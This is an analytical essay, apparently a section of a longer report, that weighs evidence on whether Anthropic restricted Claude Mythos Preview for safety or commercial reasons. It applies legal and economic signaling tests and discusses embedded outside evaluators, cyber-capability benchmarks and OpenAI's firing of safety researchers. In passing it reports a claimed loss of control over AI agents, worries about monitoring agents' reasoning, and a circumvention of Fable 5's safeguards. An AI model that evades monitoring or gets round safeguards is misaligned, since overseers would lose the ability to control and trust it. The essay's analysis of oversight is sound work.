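American courts use a version of this question called the same-decision test. It comes from the case of Doyle, an untenured Ohio teacher whose school board declined to renew his contract in 1971. Doyle had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, and the courts treated his call as protected speech. He had also got into an argument in which a colleague slapped him, quarrelled with cafeteria staff, sworn about students and made an obscene gesture at two girls. The board's letter cited both the radio call and the gesture. A lower court ordered the board to take him back with back pay because the call had played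 a "substantial part" in its decision.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*, Rehnquist (1977) wrote that such a rule could leave an employee better off for making the call than for doing nothing. A teacher whom the board would have dropped anyway could save his job by calling a radio station first. Under the Court's test, the employee must first show that the protected speech was a motivating factor. The employer can then defend itself by showing that, more probably than not, it would have made the same decision without the speech. The courts later found for the board.

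For an AI company, the test is whether it would have withheld the model without the commercial reason. Critics who find an internal document about the cost of serving a model have shown a motivating factor, which is only the first step. The *Mt. Healthy* rule would then put the burden of proof on the company. That seems reasonable, since the company has the minutes, capacity plans and sales forecasts. But the public, unlike a court, can't order a company to hand over its records. If a company offers no proof, outsiders should go back to their earlier estimate of the safety motive rather than assume that the company has failed the test.

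The answer also depends on which commercial condition we imagine changing. A company might still withhold its model if there were no chip shortage, but might release it within a week if a rival had an equally good one. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the company's restraint depends on its rivals in roughly this way, which someone who asks only about chips would miss.

### Beliefs that suit the business

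The same-decision test works best when people know why they are making a decision. Ben Thompson described a harder case in Stratechery in June 2026. He argued that Anthropic's safety justifications work because, "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications", and that the company sincerely believes it alone takes the danger seriously enough. He called it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that every policy this belief produces is good for business.

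Thompson discusses two policies that Anthropic announced along with Fable 5. Under the first, it would keep data on all use for 30 days, including data from business customers it had promised to keep none from. Anthropic said it needed the data to stop people from getting around its safeguards and would not train on it, but Thompson expects that it eventually will. Under the second, the model would give worse help to anyone building a competing frontier model, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it did not want to speed up developers who might have weaker safeguards. After criticism, it switched to openly passing such requests to an older model.

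The coincidence of safety and profit is weaker evidence against sincerity than it sounds. Thompson's history includes three policies that fit the pattern: the data policy, the limits on rivals and the restriction of Mythos. If safety and profit aligned half the time by chance, three policies in a row would suit the business one time in eight, while ten in a row would do so only about once in a thousand. The history also includes a policy that does not obviously fit, Anthropic's insistence on tighter limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which caused a falling-out with the Department of War.

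Even a perfect match would not show that anyone was lying. A company can arrive at convenient beliefs honestly. It hires people who share its view and loses those who don't, and it drops ideas that would ruin it before they become policy. When the evidence about a danger is unclear, its managers have an incentive to believe the profitable reading. Thompson thinks that Anthropic's mission helps it recruit researchers, while OpenAI lost many of its own, often to Anthropic, because of internal conflict over what kind of company to be. The essay's closest comparison is with Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, though Thompson concedes that they often were good for them.

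For such a company, the result of the same-decision test depends on when the commercial benefit is removed. The company would still withhold its model if the benefit disappeared the day before the decision and everyone's beliefs stayed the same. But if the benefit had disappeared a few years earlier, its leaders might never have come to think that withholding was necessary.

The earlier figures for linked motives fit this situation if the commercial motive produced the link by shaping what people believed. Of the 4,000 companies with a commercial motive, 800 (20%) also had the safety motive, compared with about 3% of the others. Finding a commercial motive therefore barely lowers our confidence in a company's sincerity, from 0.23 to 0.20. But even if we are right about what the company believes, we could be badly wrong about what it will do next. If the commercial motive later disappeared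 and beliefs followed, only about 3% of these companies would still have a safety motive strong enough to make them hold back.

"The real reason" can therefore mean two things. If we want to know whether the leaders are honest, the real reason is what they believe, and the belief's convenient origin does not make them liars. They may not know that origin themselves, since Kant doubted that even strict self-examination could fully uncover a person's hidden motives. If we want to know whether to rely on their restraint, the real reason is whatever keeps the belief in place. Anthropic argued for dropping its promise to pause on the grounds that stopping alone could make the world less safe. That may well be correct, but it is also the conclusion that a company with $475 billion of computing commitments would find easiest to accept.

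## What evidence would separate the two explanations?

Outsiders can't observe what a company's leaders believe, so they have to infer it from what the company says and does. Its statements are usually weaker evidence than its actions, for reasons economists worked out long ago.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied cheap talk, or messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't check. In their model, a sender who knows the facts describes them to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The sender prefers a somewhat different action from the one that is best for the receiver. Crawford and Sobel showed that the further apart the two sides' interests are, the less the messages can convey.

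Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants to estimate it correctly, but the company wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high, perhaps because alarm brings publicity. If the company named an exact figure, the public would expect exaggeration and mark it down, so the company would exaggerate more. In this example, the company can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If it wants the estimate to be at least 0.25 too high, the public can learn nothing from the announcement, even if the announcement is true.

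An action can reveal more than a statement if it costs some people more than others. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by Michael Spence, describes a hypothetical job market where employers can't tell good workers, who produce 2 units, from poor workers, who produce 1. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but each year of it costs a good worker half a unit and a poor worker 1 unit. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else. That much schooling raises a worker's pay by 1 but costs a good worker 0.75 and a poor worker 1.5, so only good workers get it, and employers can identify them by it. If it cost everyone 0.75, poor workers would get it too, and employers would learn nothing from it.

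A costly signal is therefore an act that is informative because a company with other motives would find it too expensive to imitate. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula that helps apply this to AI. A laboratory chooses the release policy with the highest value of

profit − χ × harm

where χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory counts as its own loss. If a release would bring in $2 billion of profit and do $10 billion of expected harm, the laboratory withholds the model only if χ is above 0.2. If a shortage of chips would make the release unprofitable, even a laboratory with a χ of zero withholds it. A high χ doesn't prove good character either, because a laboratory may count the harm only because courts would make it pay.

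### Tests based on the company's conduct

One of the better tests is whether the company followed a rule it set before it knew the commercial stakes. Someone writing a rule in 2023 can't know whether the company will be short of chips in 2026. If the rule names a capability, a way to measure it and a consequence, and the company later withholds a model that meets those conditions, the commercial explanation is right only if the company also happened to have a business reason to withhold that model. A company with commercial motives is more likely to loosen a rule that costs it money, or to withhold a model that no rule covered.

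Small edits to a policy can spoil this test. Anthropic's first scaling policy required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective compute. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticises a revision that changed the three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. That is a sensible reason, but the change also reduced the burden on the company. Obsolete reports that when Anthropic dropped its promise to define the fourth safety level in advance, its version history did not highlight the change, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it. Outsiders should compare a decision with the dated version of the policy that was in force before the company trained the model.

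A model's release date can separate the two explanations when new safeguards and new chips arrive at different times. If the chips arrive in May and the safeguards in September, a company that fears harm would wait until September, while one that was only short of chips would release in May. If both arrive in the same month, the date fits either explanation. The company also decides when its safeguards are good enough, so it can declare them finished on the day the chips are ready. The release date is therefore more convincing evidence if outside testers tried to break the safeguards before and after they were improved.

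Who gets early access, and for which uses, is also informative, since a company that is only short of chips can ration them by price. For models that find software flaws, Commey's paper suggests a closer check. A head start helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before attackers get a comparable model elsewhere and before the public release. On Commey's assumptions, the chance of this for a typical defender is

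μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, which means that skilled attackers need about a year on average. If defenders need six months on average (μ = 2), a three-month head start gives them a 35% chance and a one-year head start 64%.

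A company that wants to protect people should therefore choose users who can quickly repair widely used software, and decide when to end the restriction based on their progress, while one that wants revenue should choose its best customers. Large technology firms often fit both descriptions, so a list of famous partners is consistent with either explanation. Giving access to volunteers who maintain free software and could never pay the list price is stronger evidence of a safety motive, although a small amount of such access is also inexpensive publicity for the company.

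When a rival releases an equally capable model, a company with commercial motives should quickly release its own to keep its customers, and a company that feared misuse also has less reason to wait. A quick release is therefore only weak evidence for the commercial explanation. Continued restraint is stronger evidence for the safety explanation, provided the company has enough chips to serve the model. The reason to wait remains if the feared harm comes from the model's own errors or disobedience, as with Google's LaMDA. People can also disagree about whether two models are equally capable. Commey points out that one model may replace another at finding software flaws without being able to carry out a whole break-in.

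A company's earlier releases show how it handles danger when it wants to sell a model. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that someone could try to use Claude Opus 4 to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". TIME published the remark, which Obsolete quotes, on the day Anthropic released the model. So a company may release a model despite giving a grave warning about it. If it withholds a later model with a similar warning, its commercial position may have changed, but the later model may also be more dangerous, or the old safeguards may not work against a new danger. A fair comparison would look at the dangers that remain after safeguards, which are harder to measure than what a model can do without them.

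### Tests based on testimony and records

If outside testers confirm that a model is dangerous, that is only modest evidence about why the company withheld it. A dangerous model is more likely to frighten its makers, but a very capable model is also expensive to run and worth protecting from copying. If competent testers find the model no more dangerous than others already on sale, the safety explanation becomes less likely, although the company may have sincerely overestimated the danger, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-2.

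Testers can also miss a danger. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining only the finished model is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while the company's own staff use the model, often long before its release. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this earlier testing, but the point is reasonable.

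Statements that carry legal liability, such as those in Anthropic's prospectus, deserve more weight than press releases. Statements of fact are the most useful, because a court can check whether a company had spare chips in April but can hardly prove what its executives feared.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires them to publish a framework for managing that risk, and OpenAI's is called the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a popular model. Fear of lawsuits can also make a company less candid, since lawyers may remove an admission of danger that a future plaintiff could use.

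Internal documents are the best evidence if they predate the announcement. A record showing that executives cancelled a launch after a bad safety test, when the company had already set chips aside for it, would be very hard to explain commercially. A memo showing that they postponed the launch for lack of chips, before anyone had tested the model's safety, would be about as strong evidence for the commercial explanation. A document that only lists costs is much weaker evidence. Lawsuits can produce a fuller record than leaks, because leakers choose which documents to release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a "loss of control" over its AI agents.

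Employees can describe discussions that left no record, but each of them saw only part of the decision. Safety researchers mostly hear the safety arguments, while accountants mostly hear the financial ones. Former employees may also resent the company, or own shares that they don't want to put at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, said he gave up equity to be free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. That suggests he is sincere, but it doesn't show how much he knew about any particular decision.

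### Rough likelihood ratios

The ratios below are judgements, because no study has measured them. Each is the probability of a result if the company would have withheld the model for safety alone, divided by the probability of the same result if it would not have. A ratio above 1 favours the safety explanation. Each ratio assumes that the result is clear.

| Test | Result favouring safety | Ratio | Result favouring commerce | Ratio |
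|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fixed in advance | A specific rule required the company to withhold | 4 | No rule required it | 0.8 |
| Timing of release | The company waits for safeguards although it has the chips | 3 | It releases when chips arrive, without better safeguards | 0.25 |
| Access and uses | Access depends on use, at the same price | 2.5 | Access depends only on price or size of order | 0.4 |
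| Rival's equal model | The company keeps withholding although it has the chips | 4 | It releases within weeks | 0.7 |
| Outside testing | Testers confirm the danger | 1.5 | Testers find nothing new | 0.5 |
| Statements with legal liability | The company states that it had enough chips | 2 | It states that chips or cost caused the delay | 0.4 |
| Internal documents and testimony | Safety concerns stopped a launch that was otherwise ready | 10 | Cost stopped the launch before the safety tests | 0.1 |
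| Earlier releases | None left a similar danger after safeguards | 1.2 | At least one did | 0.5 |

Suppose we start from the probability of 0.21 in the earlier example with two motives, which already counts the decision to withhold. In odds, that is 0.27 to 1. We then learn that the company waited for better safeguards although it had the chips, that access depended on use, that testers confirmed the danger, and that the company had once released a model with a similar remaining danger:

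0.27 × 3 × 2.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60

This multiplication is correct only if, under each explanation, learning one result doesn't change how probable the others are. Suppose the new safeguard was a filter that sorts requests by use. Any company with such a filter will probably make access depend on use, whatever its motive, so the second ratio should be perhaps 1.2 instead of 2.5. The probability then falls to 0.42, whereas using 2.5 would count the filter twice and put the probability above one half.

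A reader can also count evidence twice by using it both to set the prior and to update it. Someone who has already lowered the prior because of a company's earlier releases should not use the last row of the table to lower it again. Ten articles about one leaked memo should also count as a single piece of evidence.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer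 data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question these as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and experts quoted by CNA consider this a threat to the evaluators' independence.

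METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an earlier project separate from the embedded team, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks (reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic therefore had both a commercial and a safety reason to withhold the evidence, which leaves outsiders with the same problem they face with a withheld model.

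METR still publicly contradicted Anthropic. It compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

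Sam Altman had also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It involves four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each on its own terms. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in a single large training run, and Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

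Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

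Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own safety tests, starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment and gives its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models, so the public will not see its findings about the kind of model that a company has withheld.

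Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, also objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody in the programme can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' descriptions confirm many of these limits.

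### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust" and violations of policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but it did not specify what the three had done.

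The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but told him this only verbally and gave no details. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations. He thought OpenAI was hinting that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports both accounts.

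Both sides have an interest in their version of the dismissals, and the public evidence can't settle which is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals make staff testimony a weaker test. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation and affirms employees' right to report to government agencies, but an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong may still decide that talking to an evaluator is too risky. So if OpenAI's staff don't object to the company's account of a withheld model, their silence is weak evidence that the account is true.

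### Which tests the access could settle

With its access at Anthropic, METR could largely settle whether a withheld model was as dangerous as the company claimed, and whether the company followed its own rules. With test records, it could also establish when the safeguards were ready. METR would find it harder to learn whether Anthropic had enough chips on that date. Anthropic's announcement lists compute as an example of commercially sensitive information, and risk assessors may have no reason to see sales forecasts. METR could ask to publish whether Anthropic had enough capacity, without giving figures, though Anthropic might want to redact even that.

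The first assessments at OpenAI will reveal less about its release decisions. Mowshowitz notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, comes closest, because OpenAI intends to provide information on how test results affect its release decisions.

Both programmes began after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so evaluators would have to reconstruct those decisions from records and interviews. Outsiders could run some of the other tests, because they can already see much of what a company told investors, which models it sold despite similar warnings, and how it responded when a rival caught up.

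## Why did Anthropic restrict Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected partners. Nine weeks later it put Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters on dangerous requests, on general sale. During those nine weeks, Anthropic improved its safeguards, obtained more chips and prepared to sell shares to the public, so the timing alone is consistent with several explanations for the restriction.

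| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| 26 March | News breaks that Anthropic has exposed draft announcements of the model |
| 7 April | Limited release to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| By mid-May | The White House asks Anthropic not to widen access |
| About 7 May | Anthropic rents computing capacity from Elon Musk |
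| 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially for its share sale |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 goes on general sale, and selected organisations get Mythos 5 |
| Days later | A US government directive takes both models offline |

### The plan before the dispute

Anthropic had written down both a safety reason and a cost reason before anyone questioned its motives. In March, a mistake in its publishing system left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to the public, including a draft blog post about the model. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the draft's plan to release the model first to organisations that would use it to secure their own software, giving them "a head start" on attackers. In the same draft, Anthropic wrote that the model was very expensive to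 serve and had to become more efficient before any general release.

So Anthropic was already citing both security and cost before the April announcement. But the plan changed between the draft and the announcement. The draft said access for paying developers would expand slowly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). On 7 April, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it no longer mentioned efficiency as a condition.

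Both reasons for caution had since grown stronger. Over about a month, Anthropic's researchers had found serious flaws in widely used software using the model. Nolan (2026) reports in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the company's annualised revenue also jumped 58% in March alone. Serving that extra demand must have taken up a good deal of computing capacity.

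Anthropic may have left out the cost in April because it had dropped its plan for a general release. The draft mentioned efficiency as a condition for that release, and a company that no longer plans one has less reason to list its conditions. A sceptic could still say that Anthropic was hiding the cost. The draft was also marketing, not a record of how executives decided. Its likelihood ratio should be close to 1, on the previous section's scale of 0.1 to 10 for internal documents.

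### What the model could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Employees with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

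Such searches were also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. Anthropic could have rationed scarce chips by charging a very high price, but that would have kept out ordinary programmers without stopping the people Anthropic said it feared, since a criminal gang or a hostile government could have paid many times $20,000.

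Outsiders could not check most of these claims in April because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model had. Anthropic reached its figure of thousands of severe flaws by assuming that the unreviewed reports are as reliable as the reviewed ones.

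Anthropic also published hashes of documents it was keeping secret, which described software flaws it said it had found. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document does. The company promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. If it had invented the flaws, people would find out by then, so the hashes are good evidence that it really had found them.

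The best outside evidence is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute. The model solved 73% of expert-level exercises in breaking into a computer to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

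The institute's test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no one was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete a second simulation involving industrial equipment. Going from 16 steps to 22 is a much smaller improvement than going from 2 Firefox attacks to 181, so the size of the improvement depended heavily on the test.

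Later results showed that the danger was growing and was not limited to Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed all of the institute's simulations. In February the institute had estimated that the hacking ability of frontier models was doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend.

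These tests make it more likely that Anthropic's leaders were really worried. They also show that a model another company released has remarkable hacking ability. That model may have been weaker than Mythos Preview or had better safeguards, but not every company withheld a model that scored high.

### Partners, rivals and permitted uses

The launch partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop AI models that compete with Claude. Competitors would be unlikely to publicly support a rival's publicity stunt if they thought the danger was imaginary. However, all three also stood to gain from the programme's success, because Google and Amazon are investors in Anthropic and, according to Anthropic's announcement, all three sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services.

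Their participation is better evidence against another commercial explanation, that Anthropic wanted to keep the model away from competitors. A company mainly trying to prevent copying would not have given it to Google. The contracts limited partners to defensive security work, but Anthropic would have had to trust them to comply or monitor them.

The partners in April were largely technology companies, along with the bank JPMorganChase, and could have been a list of the customers Anthropic most wanted. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries joined in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company choosing partners mainly to increase sales would probably not have prioritised water utilities.

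The usage credits had a commercial side too, because a programme that protects hospitals can also help a company enter the security market. If roughly 50 organisations had shared the $100 million evenly, each would have received about $2 million of free use, enough to build the model into its security work and become a paying customer afterwards. Anthropic also began selling Claude Security, which uses the company's public models to scan software for flaws.

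By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei told Bloomberg Mythos had found 271 in Firefox alone. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, was now holding up the work.

A nine-week head start gives a typical defender only a 27% chance of finishing that work in time, according to Commey's formula from the previous section. This again assumes that defenders need six months on average and skilled attackers about a year. If Anthropic had released the hacking ability to everyone in June, the head start would have done little for most defenders. But Fable 5 passes hacking requests to an older model, so Anthropic did not release the ability to everyone.

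### How short of chips was Anthropic?

Amodei's figures show that Anthropic was under strain. He told Bloomberg that the company had planned for its computing capacity to grow tenfold in a year, which works out at about 1.8 times in a quarter. Revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic could serve the extra demand only by using spare capacity, taking chips from research, running its models more efficiently or charging more for each chip-hour. The Edge Singapore reports that the company also had trouble keeping its services online at times.

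Amodei rejected the criticism behind these reports and said that Anthropic withheld Mythos because of the risk of cyberattacks. He said that the company had not bought too little compute "by any reasonable standard", because no sensible company would have planned for growth that fast. That defence is reasonable, but a company can plan sensibly and still run short. He also conceded that capacity was tight that spring when he called the surge in demand a "locally extreme explosion".

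OpenAI told investors about the same shortage two days after the announcement, but its note added no evidence about Mythos beyond Ben Thompson's argument. Richard Whaling, the lead researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, had less of a stake. He told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's concern about misuse but thought the company probably also lacked the chips to serve the model at scale. Whaling had no inside knowledge of Anthropic's capacity, but his explanation, which combines both causes, fits the leaked draft better than either cause alone.

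Another reason for the delay was that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Officials were apparently worried that the model's abilities would reach the wrong people. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Anthropic had wanted to expand access from about 50 organisations to about 120, according to AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026).

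If another 70 organisations would have overloaded Anthropic, it could not have sold Mythos Preview to the public in April, whatever it thought of the danger. But officials were protecting their own access to the model, which the National Security Agency was already using to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. In mid-May, Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that compute had not been the limiting factor and was even less of an excuse now that Anthropic could use Colossus 1, one of Musk's data centres. His argument concerned a programme for about 120 organisations, and serving millions of paying users would take far more chips.

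The request came after the April announcement, so it can't explain the original restriction, but it may explain part of the wait that followed. It also suggests Anthropic wanted to widen access sooner than it did. By 2 June the company was adding 150 organisations, more than twice the increase officials had opposed, and said it had worked closely with the government beforehand. Either the new chips had resolved the officials' objection or the officials had changed their minds about the danger.

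### Price, reputation and the share sale

The price of Mythos Preview, five times that of Opus, is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because sales to a few security customers could not by themselves have made the restriction worthwhile. Anthropic limited access to a few dozen organisations and gave them up to $100 million in free use. Even if they had spent another $100 million, that would have been about a day's revenue for a company earning $30 billion a year.

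Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, made a better commercial case. He told Nolan that working closely with a small group of companies "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Those officers decide whether a bank or an insurer may use Claude at all. If the restriction persuaded them that Anthropic was careful, it could bring in business for years, including for products other than Mythos.

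The reputational benefit is hard to measure, and Anthropic could have obtained much of it by giving security teams access first and then widening access gradually, as its March draft described. The reputational explanation therefore fits the partnership well, but it fits Anthropic's refusal to set a date for general release less well.

The coming share sale is even weaker evidence of Anthropic's motive. A company about to sell shares wants to look responsible, but it also wants to show growing revenue from its best product. Anthropic was worth about $380 billion when it announced Mythos Preview and an estimated $965 billion by the end of May. Investors evidently did not mind the restriction, but they might have paid even more if Anthropic had been selling the model, so the rise doesn't show that withholding it was profitable.

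### A decision outside the scaling policy

The System Card says in a footnote that the decision to restrict Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy could hardly have required it, because Anthropic applied the policy to chemical and biological weapons, models that might act against their makers' wishes, and automated research, and discussed hacking separately. Anthropic also concluded that the catastrophic risks from the model remained low.

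That conclusion is consistent with the decision to restrict the model, because the policy uses "catastrophic" only for threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems. A wave of cyberattacks on hospitals and banks could do enormous damage and still fall far short of that standard.

One of the better tests of motive is whether a company followed a rule it set before it knew the commercial stakes, but the footnote means that test isn't available here. The previous section gave the absence of such a rule a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which makes the safety explanation only slightly less probable.

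The footnote also shows that Anthropic went further than its policy required and said so. If the company had wanted an excuse, it could have hinted that the policy left it no choice. But it also had reasons to avoid such a hint, since readers could have checked it against the published policy, and admitting to a binding rule would have limited the company's choices with later models.

The System Card is less definite about the reason. It attributes the decision "largely" to the model's hacking abilities, which leaves room for other reasons. It also describes a 24-hour test in February, before any public announcement, in which Anthropic's staff checked whether the model might damage the company's own systems. This was the first time the company had run such a test before giving most employees access to a model. The test shows that staff were worried, but a one-day delay costs very little,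 so it doesn't show that Anthropic would have given up much revenue.

### From "yet to develop" to general sale in a week

The safety explanation is hardest to reconcile with events in early June. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would need highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". Seven days later, it put Fable 5 on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) confirms that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model.

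The two statements are compatible on a close reading of the June announcement. Anthropic was looking for a safeguard that could block attackers while letting defenders work, which is difficult because both may make the same request. Fable 5 avoids the problem by using a filter to send requests that appear to be about hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8, whoever makes them. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate security and scientific work would also go to the older model.

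If a blunt filter was good enough in June, why didn't Anthropic use one in April? It was already running filters for chemical and biological weapons on Mythos Preview. At least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without rerouting, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the people Anthropic turned away that spring probably wanted help with ordinary programming or office work.

Building a filter for a new danger takes time, as does paying people to try to get past it. Someone apparently got past Fable 5's safeguards soon after the launch, which suggests that safeguards released in April would have been weaker and that Anthropic needed the extra time. But it also suggests that Anthropic released the model as soon as it thought the filter was adequate, with little margin for error, which counts against the idea that it would wait as long as safety required.

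The dates don't show whether safeguards or a shortage of chips delayed the release of Fable 5. On 7 May, about a month before the model came out, Fortune reported that Anthropic would pay Musk $4 billion for computing capacity. Anthropic may have had those chips ready at once and waited several weeks for its filter, or it may have needed the month to put the chips to work and released the model as soon as it could serve it.

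Cost could explain the timing just as well. The price of the Mythos class fell by 60% between April and June. Anthropic may have cut its profit margin, but a large part of the drop probably came from better efficiency, which the March draft had listed as a condition for general release. By 9 June, Anthropic had its filter, more chips and a cheaper model, and it had filed for its share sale just over a week earlier.

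To tell these explanations apart, we would need Anthropic to show what it was still waiting for in the last week of May. Its 2 June announcement suggests it was waiting for safeguards, but the company wrote that announcement for the public.

### Limits on helping rivals

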